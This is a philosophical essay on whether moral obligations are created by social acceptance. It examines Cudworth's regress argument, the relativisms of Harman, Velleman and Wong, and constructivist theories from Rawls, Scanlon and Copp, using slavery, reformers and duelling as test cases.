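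A believer who thinks that every duty comes from God's commands has to explain why God's commands create duties when her neighbour's do not, so she says that people ought to do what God commands. Schroeder points out that this could mean either that *if* God commands people to do something, they ought to do it, or that people already have a duty to obey God. The first claim could be true even if God had never commanded anything and nobody had any duties. It is enough to distinguish God from the neighbour, but Cudworth's argument works only if the believer also needs the second claim.

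Many duties arise from a duty the person already has, so it is easy to think that every created duty does. Schroeder imagines a student, Rachel, whose poetry teacher has told her to spend an hour each morning writing about whatever is on her mind. On Thursday she is thinking about Phil's smile, so she ought to write about it. Her thoughts create this duty only because she already has a duty to do the assignment. Cudworth explained promises in the same way.

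But few explanations outside ethics work like this. If Marcus goes to Milwaukee, he will be north of Chicago. That is true even while he is at the South Pole, where he is not north of anything. To explain it, we need only the facts that Milwaukee is north of Chicago and that being north of a place just *is* being somewhere north of it. We do not have to find a place that Marcus was already north of. Similarly, the believer could say that having a duty to act just *is* being commanded by God to act. Her "if" claim would then follow without an earlier duty to obey.

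Schroeder also argues that if only a duty could explain a duty, we would have to reject far more than theories about God. For example, some consequentialists think that whenever we ought to do something, this is because it will do the most good. Cudworth's reasoning would require an earlier duty to do the most good, which the theory could not explain without circularity. Yet few philosophers think this makes consequentialism incoherent. Or suppose that John ought to ski because he enjoys it, while Jim ought to help his sister study. If only a duty can explain a duty, any explanation of this difference must include a duty that everybody has. Someone who believed in John's and Jim's duties but doubted that there were any universal ones would then be contradicting himself, and he does not seem to be.

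Cudworth replied to the believer that "just" and "unjust" are not merely other names for what somebody has willed and commanded. Richard Price later argued that if "right" meant "commanded", it would be absurd to ask whether it is right to obey a command, and it plainly isn't absurd. G. E. Moore made a similar point in the twentieth century, now known as the open question argument. But the argument may show only that the words differ in meaning. People could sensibly ask whether water was H2O before chemists discovered that it was. Schroeder concludes that Cudworth's argument cannot refute theories of what obligation consists in, because it works only if we already have another reason to reject them.

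A conventionalist can therefore avoid the regress by saying that having an obligation is just being required to do something by the rules in force in one's group. But this seems false, because it implies that lower-caste passengers have an obligation to let everyone else board first. The conventionalist could restrict the claim to rules that treat people as equals, but then she would have to explain why only those rules impose obligations. If she says that the other rules do not deserve obedience, she is judging rules by a standard that does not seem to come from the rules themselves.

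Her task is harder if, as Väyrynen proposes in *Normative Explanation and Justification*, a complete explanation of why something is wrong, good or unfair must mention features that go at least some way towards justifying certain actions or attitudes. No similar condition applies to the Milwaukee example, because Marcus's location needs no justification. "Everyone here accepts the rule" may go some way towards justifying a visitor's taking off her shoes at the temple, but it does little to justify making some passengers wait because of their caste.

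Even if the conventionalist's theory of obligation is true, Londoners did not make it true by accepting it. The theory allows that people created every duty, but it still depends on a truth about duties, and nobody created that truth.

### Rules that officials simply accept

The regress argument also depends on the assumption that a chain of accepted rules cannot end in an accepted rule. Yet chains of legal rules seem to end in just this way. In *The Foundations of a Legal System*, another chapter of *The Concept of Law*, Hart gives the example of a by-law of the Oxfordshire County Council. The by-law is valid because the council made it under powers it received from an order by the Minister of Health. The order is valid because a statute allowed the minister to make it. The statute is valid under the rule that whatever the Queen in Parliament enacts is law, and no further rule makes that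 rule valid.

Hart called a rule of this kind a *rule of recognition*, because officials use it to recognise what counts as law. He thought it was neither valid nor invalid. Officials just accept it, and we can tell whether it exists by looking at what they do. Saying that we assume its validity but cannot prove it, he argued, is like saying that we assume but can never prove that the standard metre bar in Paris is correct.

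Hart noted that if Parliament passed a statute saying that its statutes are law, that statute would get its own legal status from an existing rule. Cudworth made the same point about a king who commands obedience, and inferred that the subjects must already have a duty to obey. For Hart, the existing rule required only a practice among officials.

Hart's chain shows only that the by-law belongs to the legal system, although a conventionalist might hope that moral obligations also end in a basic rule that a society simply follows. Hart himself said that we can still ask whether the rule of recognition does more good than harm, and whether anyone has a moral obligation to support it. These questions are separate from whether a by-law is valid, and we cannot answer them by applying the rule.

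A legal system also does not require most people to accept its basic rule. Officials must accept it, but Hart thought that citizens might obey purely out of fear. He wrote that such a society might be "deplorably sheeplike" and that "the sheep might end in the slaughter-house", but it would still have law. In the terms used earlier, the chain ends in a formal requirement, which leaves open whether citizens have any reason to comply apart from fear.

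The conventionalist could reply that moral questions about the law are also answered by accepted rules, the society's moral ones, and that these too rest on one that people simply accept. The example of the metre bar suggests what is wrong with this reply. The bar settles how long a metre is, but it gives an American carpenter no reason to stop using feet. If a society's basic moral rule were like the bar, it would settle what counts as wrong in that society, but a person who preferred other rules could still ask why she should care.

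Conventionalists can fairly say that realists also end their justifications with something they simply accept, perhaps that torture is wrong because it causes agony. But "it causes agony" seems a good place for a justification to stop, while "people here accept the rule" often does not.

### From an uncreated duty to moral realism

Even if the regress argument succeeds, and people have at least one duty that no group created by accepting a rule, that duty might rest on ideal endorsement, as Scanlon's principle does, rather than on a mind-independent standard.

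A duty could also come from the nature of agency. Korsgaard gives the example of taking the means to one's ends. If I intend to catch the noon train, and do not merely wish I could, I have committed myself to doing what catching it requires. Kant thought this is why I have a reason to leave for the station, and Korsgaard points out that we don't need a special kind of fact to explain it. She thinks moral duties have a similar source in the will.

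Even Cudworth, who believed in an eternal justice that nobody made, said that the "Intellectual Nature" of the person commanded obliges that person to obey. A Kantian could say something very similar.

Korsgaard compares the realist's use of the regress to an old argument for God's existence. According to that argument, everything that might not have existed needs a cause, so something must exist necessarily, and that is God. Hume objected that, for all the argument shows, the necessary being could be the material universe. Similarly, even if some duty must be basic, the regress argument does not establish which one. It could be the duty to keep promises, to do the most good, or to follow the customs of one's country. The argument also depends on the premise that people have some duties, which a person who asks why she must do anything may not grant. Korsgaard complains that realists find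 they need a place to stop and then simply announce that they have reached it.

This is a fair criticism of anyone who infers realism from the regress alone, but constructivists face a version of the same problem. If a friend asks why she should care what people would accept under fair conditions, a constructivist cannot answer that those people would also accept a rule telling her to care, because that would be like the king's law requiring his subjects to obey him. He could say that being wrong just consists in being forbidden by rules that such people would accept, which relies on the kind of explanation Schroeder defends. Or he could argue that she already cares, because anyone who acts for reasons is committed to caring.

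## Actual endorsement as the only standard

The extreme conventionalist answer to Cudworth's regress is that there is no standard above the rules a group accepts, so the group cannot be mistaken in accepting them. Testini calls this "brute" conventionalism and finds its implications unpalatably conservative. Gilbert Harman, J. David Velleman and David Wong, the best-known recent relativists, agree that morality comes from groups, but none of them accepts the extreme form.

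### Harman's agreements

Harman (2015), in *Una defensa del relativismo moral*, the Spanish edition of a 1975 article, compares "wrong" with "large". A dog can be large compared with chihuahuas but not compared with dogs in general, and it makes no sense to ask whether it is large without comparing it to anything. Similarly, Harman argues, an action can be wrong only in relation to an agreement. People have an agreement in this sense, even an unspoken one, when each intends to keep to certain principles on the understanding that the others intend to as well.

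Harman imagines a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, who was raised to respect the "family" and despise everyone else, and whose job today is to kill a bank manager. If we told him that he ought not to, he would laugh. Harman thinks that saying this would misuse the language, although we can call him a criminal and send the police after him. Harman also thinks it sounds too weak to say that Hitler ought not to have ordered the extermination of the Jews. It sounds weak because Hitler seems to have been beyond the reach of anything we could have appealed to, not because of the size of the crime. If we picture Stalin agonising over the millions his policies would kill, we can naturally say that he ought not to have gone ahead.

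Harman calls "he ought not to have done it" and "it was wrong of him to do it" *inner judgments*, and argues as follows:

1. Someone who makes an inner judgment implies that the person judged had a reason to act differently, and that she and her audience endorse this reason.
2. People's reasons come from their goals, desires and intentions.
3. So an inner judgment presupposes motives that the speaker, the audience and the person judged all share.
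4. The best hypothesis is that these motives are intentions to keep an agreement.
5. So inner judgments presuppose an agreement among all three.

Harman writes "ought" as a four-place relation, Ought(A, D, C, M). This means that, given motives M and considerations C, D is the action that agent A has the best reasons to take. Speakers rarely mention M, just as they rarely say what a large dog is large compared with.

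The evidence for step 4 is that most people think a doctor may not cut up one patient to save five others with his organs. They evidently take the duty not to harm more seriously than the duty to help. Harman thinks bargaining explains this. Everyone, rich or poor, strong or weak, gains from a rule against harming one another. But the rich and strong would do most of the helping under an equally strict rule of mutual aid, so they would agree only to a weaker one. However, someone who believes the patient has a right to his own organs can explain the same opinion without appealing to a bargain.

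Step 2 is the assumption that Foot made in 1972 and later dropped. Harman admits that he assumes it without argument and that Kant disagrees. If we reject it, we can say that the killer ought to spare Ortcutt and that he laughs because he doesn't care. Saying that he ought to may sound odd only because it is useless, and in Hitler's case because it leaves out so much.

Harman has a neat answer to Hume's question of why people must keep their agreements. The agreements he has in mind consist of intentions, and anyone who intends to do something is already motivated to do it. But in Harman's example, an employee of Murder, Incorporated also has an agreement with the "family", and relative to that agreement he presumably ought to shoot Ortcutt, his assigned target.

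Harman's theory covers only inner judgments. He neither asserts nor denies that some moralities are objectively better than others, so he leaves open whether there is a standard higher than what groups accept.

### Velleman's directions

Velleman (2015), in *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, denies that there are any universal norms of conduct, so he has to explain how a local custom can bind anyone. An ethnographer who writes "Female circumcision is permissible among the Kikuyu" is describing a custom, not telling anybody what to do.

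Velleman compares moral claims with directions. A man walking south down Fifth Avenue asks the way to Washington Square, and a passer-by tells him that it is straight ahead. "Washington Square is straight ahead of David Velleman at noon on 1 January 2020" states the same fact, but it would help him only if he knew that he was David Velleman and what time it was. Likewise, when one Kikuyu tells another that the practice is permissible, the claim can guide them because "for us" is left unspoken. On this view, asking who is right apart from any community is as pointless as asking for directions without a starting point.

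Velleman thinks custom gets its force from a drive to live among other people. To deal with others, we have to understand them quickly and make ourselves understood, so members of a community converge on similar ways of feeling and acting. In Greenwich Village, the fact that Hannah Arendt was a widely cited scholar is a reason to admire her. The villagers' habit of admiring scholars provides the setting in which scholarship counts as a reason, much as the Earth gives rocks their weight, but the habit is not part of the reason itself.

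The drive to be understood explains why people rarely stray far from custom, but it seems a poor basis for a ban on theft, since everybody understands a man who steals because he wants the money. The need to be intelligible also operates in every community, so Velleman relies on something that no group created by accepting it. He calls norms that arise in every community "ubiquitous" rather than universal, because each community has them separately, and he denies that any moral norm is ubiquitous.

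### Wong's limits

According to Wong's *Natural Moralities* (2006), a morality must promote social cooperation and help individuals flourish, and human nature limits which codes can do this. People are partly selfish, so an adequate code must include some norm of returning good for good. People also become capable agents through the care of those close to them, so the code must leave room for special duties to family. Many codes meet these conditions, and among them, the norms a group accepts determine what is morally true for its members. One society may put community first and another individual rights, without either being mistaken. Wong (2023), in *Moral Relativism and Pluralism*, calls the result a "bounded plurality" of true moralities.

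Wong can therefore say that some groups accept bad codes. But no group created the limits by accepting them, so actual endorsement is not his only standard. The limits are also open to dispute. In a review of *Natural Moralities*, Gowans notes that Mahayana Buddhists think everyone can overcome self-interest completely. If they are right, a morality might work without relying on people to return good for good.

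### Whose rules count

Suppose, for simplicity, that in 1850 everyone in Boston rejects slavery and everyone in South Carolina accepts it. An abolitionist in Boston says that a planter in South Carolina does wrong to own slaves. *Agent relativists* judge people by the rules of their own group, so they must say that the abolitionist is mistaken. *Appraiser relativists* judge by the speaker's rules, so they must say that her claim is true, and that the planter also speaks truly when he says that he does nothing wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) describes appraiser relativism as the more common view and interprets Harman as combining the two, because he requires the speaker and the person judged to be parties to the same agreement.

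Appraiser relativism lets outsiders condemn slavery, but it implies that the abolitionist and the planter don't contradict each other, though they seem to. They are like two people in different cities, one saying that it is raining and the other that it isn't. Velleman answers that they have a practical disagreement. The abolitionist wants the slaves freed and the planter doesn't, although there is no single claim that one affirms and the other denies.

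In *What Is Moral Relativism?*, Harman defines one version of relativism as the view that different people can be subject to different *ultimate* demands. According to a handout from MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics*, this happens when one person is subject to a demand, another is subject only to different ones, and no deeper demand on both of them explains the difference. A difference in duties is therefore not enough for relativism. Drivers must keep left in London and right in Rome, but a single duty not to endanger people explains both rules.

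### Reasons for the view

Societies have disagreed about polygamy, arranged marriage, suicide for the sake of honour and the punishment of blasphemy. Velleman bases the case for relativism on this variation and on the fact that nobody has shown one set of norms to be valid for everybody, though he does not claim that this proves relativism. Some of the variation is shallow, as when two societies both care about human welfare and differ only in their circumstances or their beliefs about the soul. Deep variation is compatible with relativism, but also with the view that nobody knows what is right, or that no moral claim is true, so a relativist has to add that each group's standards have authority over its own members.

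Wong appeals to what he calls moral ambivalence. Sometimes we disagree with a person, see that she is being reasonable, and become less sure that our own view is the only right one. Wong thinks the existence of several true moralities explains this best. Gowans doubts that many people feel this way, and suspects that ambivalence more often results from accepting relativism than leads to it.

Another argument that moral rules are social products, like table manners, is based on how children learn them. The same adults teach children not to steal and not to slurp their soup, often through the same scoldings. Had the children grown up elsewhere, they would have absorbed other rules, as the employee of Murder, Incorporated did. But children also learn arithmetic from adults, and nobody thinks that seven and five make twelve because teachers accept it.

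The argument from economy is that we already believe in customs, desires and institutions, so we should use them to explain obligation if we can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral anti-realism notes that practical demands seem easier to explain if we create them than if they exist independently of us. It adds that error theorists and expressivists have even less to explain, because they don't have to account for moral facts. Economy alone would therefore favor one of those views over relativism, so relativists have to argue that local obligations are real enough to be worth explaining.

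### The society that accepts slavery

The most familiar objection has five steps:

1. If nothing stands above what a society accepts, then a practice it accepts is not wrong there.
2. Some societies have accepted slavery.
3. So slavery was not wrong in those societies.
4. But slavery was wrong there.
5. So something stands above what a society accepts.

One reply questions the second step. The slaves of South Carolina lived in its society, and few of them can have endorsed their condition. Counting them as members makes it doubtful that the society accepted slavery, and a relativist who excludes them has to explain why without simply relying on the owners' view of who belonged.

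Harman removes this complication by imagining two societies in which everyone accepts hereditary slavery, including the slaves. In the first, other principles that people accept count against slavery, and only a myth that slaves are less than human hides the conflict. By that society's own agreement, the owners ought to free their slaves. In the second, people accept no such principle. Harman says we can still call this society unjust and say that slavery ought not to exist there, but we cannot say it was wrong of the owners to keep slaves.

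Harman thinks the second society unlikely, because treating people differently according to whether they were born slave or free is arbitrary, and people feel some pressure to make their attitudes cohere. But people also dislike change and want to keep what they have, so the owners might on balance have no reason to give up slavery. Slaves can change that balance by organising and threatening to rebel, which animals cannot do. This plausibly explains how some owners come to change their minds, but as an account of what owners ought to do, it makes the slaves' claim to freedom depend on how much trouble they can cause.

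Wong might argue that slavery fails at the tasks of morality because it sacrifices the slaves' flourishing. This argument works only if a morality has to serve everyone's flourishing, including that of slaves. That requirement seems right, but it sounds more like a moral principle than a finding about human nature.

An appraiser relativist, who judges acts by the speaker's rules, can reject the first step and say that slavery in South Carolina was wrong. But she must also grant that if we came to accept slavery, it would be true for us to say that the planters had done nothing wrong.

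The remaining option is to accept the conclusion. A relativist can say that the fourth step begs the question, since it assumes that slavery was wrong regardless of what people there accepted. Critics can reply that they are more certain of the fourth step than of any premise in the case for relativism. That reply seems reasonable, given how weak the arguments from variation, learning and economy are on their own.

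### The reformer

If a society's rules determine what is wrong there, reformers seem to be in an impossible position:

1. An accepted practice is not wrong in the society that accepts it.
2. A reformer says that a practice her society accepts is wrong.
3. So every reformer is mistaken, at least until she has persuaded enough people.
4. But some reformers were right before anyone agreed with them.

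The best reply distinguishes what people think their principles allow from what those principles imply. In a speech in Rochester, New York, on 5 July 1852, Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, asked whether the principles of the Declaration of Independence extended to him. He also said that Virginia had seventy-two crimes for which a black man could be put to death, and that Southern states punished anyone who taught a slave to read. Because nobody passes such laws about cattle, Douglass concluded that slaveholders already acknowledged that slaves were responsible human beings, whatever they said when defending slavery.

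Douglass could thus accuse Americans of breaking rules they professed and of contradicting beliefs they acted on. But a relativist must decide which rules count as the society's. If only practised rules count, the principle in force in 1852 was something like "all white men are equal", and Douglass was wrong about what it implied. If professed principles count, a society can be bound by principles that hardly anyone follows. And if the relativist says that Americans would have rejected slavery had they thought clearly and consistently, she is appealing to ideal endorsement. David Copp's theory also moves away from actual endorsement, since it holds that a society is bound by the code it would be rational for that society to choose.

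The reply also works only where a society has suitable principles. Velleman allows a dissenter to say "I think we all admire the wrong sort of person", but holds that his justification will fail unless it leads back to attitudes that are somehow ordinary. Harman allows a person to have a private morality, as some pacifists do, but thinks she can use it to make inner judgments only about herself. So an abolitionist in Harman's second society could say that the system is unjust and that it would be wrong for her to own slaves, but not that her neighbours ought to free theirs.

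### Belonging to several groups

Velleman writes as if everyone belonged to exactly one community, and admits that this is a false but helpful idealisation. The objection to it is that people belong to several groups at once, such as a nation, a religion and a profession. These groups sometimes have conflicting rules, and they share no rule for deciding which should prevail. If moral truth depends on the rules of one's group, as the relativist holds, then the same act can be both wrong and permissible for the same person, unless some further standard determines which group matters.

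Gowans imagines a few Confucian families in the United States who think that their mostly individualistic society has its priorities wrong. They are mistaken by American norms. Wong would say that their views are correct according to the Confucian tradition, but the families are also American, and Gowans finds no account in Wong's book of what is true for people in their position.

A relativist could accept that people whose groups have conflicting rules face a real dilemma, with two sets of duties and no correct way to choose between them. But such conflicts are common, so the theory would often fail to settle what someone should do. The relativist could instead say that each person is bound by the standards they identify with most. But then the group no longer has authority over its members, and it is hard to see how anyone could be wrong about their own obligations.

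### Whether change can be progress

Most people think that abolishing slavery was an improvement and not merely a change. The objection is that relativists cannot agree:

1. A change is progress only if some standard that applies both before and after it favours the later state.
2. If nothing stands above what a society accepts, the only standards are those it accepts at each time.
3. The earlier standards favour the earlier practice, and the later standards favour the later one.
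4. So no moral change is progress.

The third premise is too strong. If Douglass read the Declaration correctly, one of the standards Americans already had in 1852 favoured abolition. Relativists can count a change as progress when a society comes to live up to principles it already held. This account works less well when the principles themselves change.

Velleman holds that ways of life exist to make people intelligible to one another. Some do this better than others, which gives him a standard that applies to every community, and by it one way of life can be more advanced than another regardless of anyone's point of view. He expects people who seek to understand each other to become recognisably more moral, because coordination favours arrangements that benefit everyone involved. But a rigid slave society, in which everyone knows exactly what to expect of everyone else, might do fairly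 well by this standard. Velleman warns that philosophers cannot judge such cases by reflection alone, and he denies that the standard is a moral one. So even if abolition made Americans more intelligible to one another, most people mean something else when they call it moral progress.

A relativist can also accept the conclusion and say that "progress" means change towards our present standards. A society that brought slavery back could then call that change progress by its own standards.

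### The duel

Duelling is a useful test because many people who kept it going also had standards that condemned it. In 1777, gentlemen from five Irish counties drew up a code at Clonmel in County Tipperary. A man who had struck another could not settle the matter with a spoken apology alone, but he could beg pardon while handing over a cane for use on his own back. The seconds who accompanied the opponents had to try to reconcile them before anyone fired. The code discouraged challenges at night, when tempers were hot, but prohibited deliberately firing into the air.

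Owens mentions the code duello as a set of rules that serves no values. Testini finds this puzzling, because the Irish code explicitly served honour, the reduction of harm and the calming of quarrels. He adds that honour codes can deter attackers and stop cycles of revenge from escalating. A fight with rules and an agreed end may well be better than a feud in which relatives take turns killing one another.

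The people who endorsed duelling were mostly gentlemen and army officers. Churches condemned the practice, and English law treated killing a man in a duel as murder, although juries were reluctant to convict. A man who refused a challenge risked being known as a coward. The custom harmed the men who were killed or wounded, as well as wives, children and creditors who had no say in whether they fought.

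Alexander Hamilton, the first US Treasury secretary, lost his eldest son in a duel in 1801. When Aaron Burr challenged him in 1804, Hamilton wrote a statement explaining why he wished to avoid the fight. He opposed duelling on religious and moral grounds, and it was illegal. His wife and children needed him, and his creditors might lose money if he died. He went anyway, partly because he thought he could not be useful in public life if he defied public prejudice by refusing. Burr shot him, and he died the next day, leaving a widow, seven children and large debts.

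Hamilton could criticise the duel by standards already in force in New York, including Christianity, the law, and his duties to his family and creditors. A relativist can therefore explain how he could be right about duelling even though many of his peers accepted it. But the code of honour was also in force, and the rules that applied to him as a gentleman conflicted with those that applied to him as a Christian, husband and debtor. He could not work out which rules to follow from the fact that people accepted them, because people accepted them all.

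Critics of duelling could also appeal to honour itself. In 1844 the British army revised its Articles of War to declare that it suited honourable men to apologise for an insult and to accept an apology frankly. Officers could now give up duelling and keep their honour. Seconds already had a duty to seek a reconciliation, so a relativist can call the change progress by a standard that duellists themselves accepted.

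If the law and the churches had approved of duels, and creditors had considered it improper to complain about them, Hamilton would have lost most of his objections. He could still have pointed out that his seven children might lose their father over an insult. But if nobody around him had counted that as a reason to refuse, he could only have argued that they would count it as one if they thought about it properly.

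## Endorsement under ideal conditions

A society that accepts duelling might stop accepting it if its members thought harder about the children of the men who lose, or if they had to decide whether to allow it without knowing who would be the better shot. Defenders of *ideal endorsement* use this difference between what a society accepts and what it would accept under such conditions to explain how a whole society can be wrong about duelling. They still agree with relativists that acceptance is the source of moral truth.

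In *Constructivism About Reasons*, Southwood explains constructivism with an example from Rawls. If people freely place fair bets and nobody cheats, whatever money each ends up with is fair. No separate fact about who ought to have the money could show that the wrong person won. A criminal trial is different, because a jury can follow every rule and still convict an innocent man. Constructivists think moral truths are like the gamblers' winnings, in that a moral answer is correct because the right procedure leads to it. But gamblers actually place their bets, whereas nobody carries out the procedures constructivists describe.

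### Rawls's veil of ignorance

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagined a meeting to choose the principles for a society's main institutions. Each person at the meeting represents one citizen and wants only what is best for that citizen. But a "veil of ignorance" hides the citizen's identity, including class, talents and religion. A representative cannot favour Protestants, since for all she knows her citizen is a Catholic. The representatives compare principles by how citizens would fare under them, and then consider whether people who grew up under those principles would come to support them. Rawls called this situation the original position. He thought the representatives would choose equal basic liberties for everyone, and would allow inequalities of wealth and power only if everyone had a fair chance at the better positions and the worst-off benefited.

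The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Political Philosophy* (2024) describes the ideals that Rawls puts into his procedure for constructing principles of justice. Citizens are free and equal, with a sense of justice and an ability to form, revise and pursue their own ideas of a good life. Society is a system of cooperation under rules that its members publicly share. Rawls did not claim to construct the ideals themselves, writing in 1993 that "we must have some material, as it were, from which to begin".

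In *Kantian Constructivism in Moral Theory*, Rawls (1980) also argued that a suitable shared point of view can make judgments about justice objective. When citizens disagree about how to live, each side can claim to see the moral truth and accuse the other of being blind to it, but this does not settle the disagreement. Rawls thought that people need objectivity for the practical purpose of agreeing on what to do. In his view, nobody who reasons from the shared point of view has special access to moral truth, and its verdicts have authority over the views of any individual or group.

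Rawls said that there are no reasons of justice apart from the procedure. If so, the fact that a law keeps Catholics out of public office counts against the law only because the representatives would choose a principle that forbids it. Speed limits turn facts into reasons in a similar way. If the limit is thirty miles an hour, the fact that a driver is doing thirty-five gives her a reason to slow down, which she might not have if the council had set the limit at forty.

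In 1993 Rawls still held that a judgment about justice is correct if it results from the right procedure, but he no longer took a position on whether there is also a moral order independent of human reasoning. He wanted people with different religions and philosophies to be able to accept his theory, and some of them believe in such an order. So the 1980 version competes with moral realism about justice, but in the later one Rawls mostly tried to avoid the dispute.

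### Scanlon's reasonable rejection

Scanlon's procedure has no veil. The people in it know who they are, and they all want principles that nobody with the same aim could reasonably reject. An act is wrong if any set of principles of this kind would forbid it. Suikkanen (2017), in *Contractualism as Restricted Constructivism*, sets out one way to apply the test:

1. For each possible set of principles, imagine a world in which nearly everyone has absorbed it.
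2. Look at the lives people lead there, and in particular at their burdens. Scanlon's examples include bodily injury, being unable to rely on what others say, and having no control over what happens to oneself.
3. Treat each person's burdens as reasons for her to reject the principles. Heavier burdens give stronger reasons.
4. Find the person with the heaviest burdens. She can reasonably reject the principles if there is an alternative under which nobody would be as badly off as she is.
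5. Keep the set that nobody can reasonably reject. Whatever it forbids is wrong.

Scanlon's own version leaves more to judgment about whose objection is strongest. In both versions, truths about right and wrong follow from truths about what people have reason to object to.

### Copp's rational society

Copp says in *Is Society-Centered Moral Theory a Contemporary Version of Natural Law Theory?* that people need shared rules to get along, deal with common problems and cooperate well enough to meet their needs. Some moral codes would serve this purpose better than others. In a 1995 book, Copp held that the correct code for a society is the one it would be rational for that society to choose. If that code prohibits theft, theft is wrong in that society.

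On this theory, a rational choice serves the chooser's needs and values. Copp thinks that all societies have the same needs. He leaves out a society's *moral* values because they might help to justify the code that the theory is supposed to assess. So the moral code that a society would rationally choose depends on its needs, its circumstances and any non-moral values it has.

The members of a society may dislike the code that it would be rational for their society to choose. Copp imagines people who firmly believe that birth control is wrong, although their society's needs make a code that permits it the rational choice. On his theory, birth control is permissible in that society and its members are mistaken. Societies in different circumstances may need different codes, so Copp treats wrongness as relative to a society, just as weight is relative to a gravitational field.

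Copp explains etiquette without appealing to anyone's choice, even a hypothetical one. Where people have a rule against wearing hats indoors, wearing one there is impolite because a more general standard requires people to follow the local rules of politeness. This standard has authority because following those rules makes for comfortable and pleasing company.

### A slaveholding society under the three tests

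Imagine a society of ninety free people and ten slaves. Suppose we can rate how well a life goes, and that free people's lives rate 10 and slaves' lives rate 1. Without slavery, everyone's life would rate 8. As in Harman's second society, everybody, including the slaves, accepts slavery.

A representative behind Rawls's veil does not know whether her citizen is a slave. If she treats the choice as a lottery and picks the highest average, she will choose slavery, because its average is 9.1 and the alternative's is 8. Rawls denied that she would gamble like this. She cannot work out her citizen's chances of being a slave, and a slave would lose the liberties he needs to form and pursue his own idea of a good life. So she will reject slavery, but partly because she already relies on Rawls's ideal of the citizen to judge how much those liberties matter.

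Scanlon's test gives the same result more directly. A slave can object that her life rates 1 when everyone's could rate at least 8. Her owner can object that abolition would reduce his rating from 10 to 8, a much weaker objection. Her acceptance of her position doesn't change the result, because the test depends on what she has reason to object to, and she may have been taught to overlook that reason.

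Under Copp's theory, the society's belief in slavery doesn't count, because it is one of the society's moral values. What matters is whether slavery helps the society meet its needs. Copp argues that a society can do this only by enabling its members to meet theirs, which counts heavily against slavery. A slaveholding society must also guard its slaves and worry about revolts. But the slaves might be few, well fed and obedient, and their work might support everyone else. Copp argues in *Does Moral Theory Need the Concept of Society?* that some things are simply wrong, even though his theory is relativist. Whether slavery is one of them seems to depend on what societies need, and most people would not expect to have to learn that before condemning slavery.

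### The Euthyphro dilemma

Russ Shafer-Landau, a moral realist, adapts Socrates' question to theories like these in *Moral Realism* (2003). He asks whether moral constraints govern the people who make the ideal choice.

Suppose the ideal conditions place no moral constraints on the people choosing the rules. The choosers may be well informed and perfectly consistent, but they need not care about fairness. They might choose slavery because it produces higher average welfare, or because they enjoy risk. If their choice made slavery right, moral truth would depend on the arbitrary preferences of imaginary people.

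Now suppose the choosers must treat everyone as free and equal. They will presumably reject slavery, but the requirement to treat people as equals did not come from their choice. If that requirement is a moral truth, at least one moral truth existed before they chose anything. The philosopher Joseph Raz similarly complained that such a test yields results only by presupposing moral views that we have to establish some other way.

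Scanlon can reply that the constraints on his procedure are reasons, which need not be moral. A slave has a reason to avoid the whip, just as she has a reason to avoid a falling branch, and neither reason depends on a theory of right and wrong. Nobody constructs such reasons, so the right and wrong constructed from them are not arbitrary. Suikkanen points out that right and wrong are also different from these reasons, since I may have decisive reason to take an umbrella even though it wouldn't be wrong to leave it at home.

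Suikkanen also argues that constructivists could not construct the reasons if they tried. Six men raped a woman in Delhi in 2012, and we are surer that they had reason not to do it than we are of any philosophical theory. Suppose that a certain procedure determines what reasons people have. If we design the procedure to guarantee that the men had this reason, we are already relying on the reason. If the procedure requires only information and consistency, it might not give them the reason, because a well-informed and consistent person could want the crime to happen.

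Scanlon's reply deals well with the charge of arbitrariness, but he may still put something moral into the procedure. The slave's reason to avoid the whip may not be a moral one, but the test also requires her owner to give that reason as much weight as his own reason to avoid being whipped. That looks like a moral requirement to treat people impartially.

Rawls can accept that he puts moral ideals into his procedure, since he said that not everything is constructed. Walden (2015), in *The Euthyphro Dilemma*, reads him as also accepting that justice depends on us, while denying that we therefore lose any objectivity worth wanting. On Rawls's theory, a whole society can be mistaken about justice, and people can reason their way to a better view. Walden is not satisfied, because people trying to be just seem to aim at something beyond their own attitudes, even their collective ones.

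Walden's solution is to make the procedure open-ended. We want morality to be within human reach but also more than our current opinions. If the procedure that settles what is just must go on indefinitely, then its answer always goes beyond what any group has concluded so far, but still depends on human activity. This would explain why moral inquiry never seems finished. But an endless procedure still needs rules, and we can ask whether those are arbitrary or moral.

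### Enoch's watch

Most philosophers who base morality on attitudes appeal to what people would accept if they were informed, impartial or ignorant of their own position in society, rather than to the attitudes people actually have. In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) asks what justifies these conditions.

I keep a good battery in my watch because I want it to show the right time, which does not depend on my watch. If the time were whatever my watch showed, I would have no such reason, since the watch would always be right. Similarly, it makes sense to consult informed and impartial people if they are better at detecting what is wrong. But a philosopher who thinks that attitudes make things wrong cannot give this explanation. She has to say why the attitudes of ignorant and biased people don't make things wrong just as well.

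She might compare wrongness with colour. Perhaps being red consists in looking red to people with normal eyesight in daylight. We can specify those conditions without supposing that such people detect a redness independent of how things look. So a theory can favour some responses over others without treating them as evidence of something else. But whether we ask slaves, owners or impartial strangers about slavery matters far more than whether we define colours by daylight or by candlelight, so the choice needs a better justification.

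Another reply is that a person with false beliefs about something does not really have an attitude to it. If a man approves of a duel because he thinks the pistols are loaded with blanks, he does not approve of what is about to happen. This is a good reason to require information but not impartiality, since a slave owner might know everything about slavery and still approve of it. Enoch's *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, a reply to the philosopher David Sobel, returns to the question of why some responses should be privileged.

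Rawls explains the veil differently. We insist that gamblers not cheat because cheating is unfair, not because honest gambling detects who ought to have the money. In the same way, the veil prevents people from tailoring principles to their own advantage. This answers Enoch only if fairness matters before anyone has chosen principles, which is what Shafer-Landau suspected.

### Rival procedures

The imaginary slaveholding society shows that a small change to a procedure can reverse its result. Representatives reject slavery if they aim to avoid the worst outcome, but accept it if they aim to maximise the average. Mark Timmons argues that constructivists cannot choose between rival sets of constructed principles without begging the question. Each procedure supports its own principles. If constructivists say that each set is true relative to its own procedure, they have become relativists.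 If they prefer the cautious procedure because slavery is wrong, they seem to rely on a moral truth that the procedure was supposed to create.

Rawls and Scanlon would test a procedure against our considered moral judgments, adjusting each to fit the other until they reach a stable state that Rawls called "reflective equilibrium". Our conviction that slavery is wrong could then be evidence for a procedure without making its verdicts true. Similarly, doctors can identify a virus by studying patients who are ill, even though the virus explains the illness. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Rawls described constructivism as a view about what the soundest moral doctrine would look like after due reflection. He did not think we had to start without convictions.

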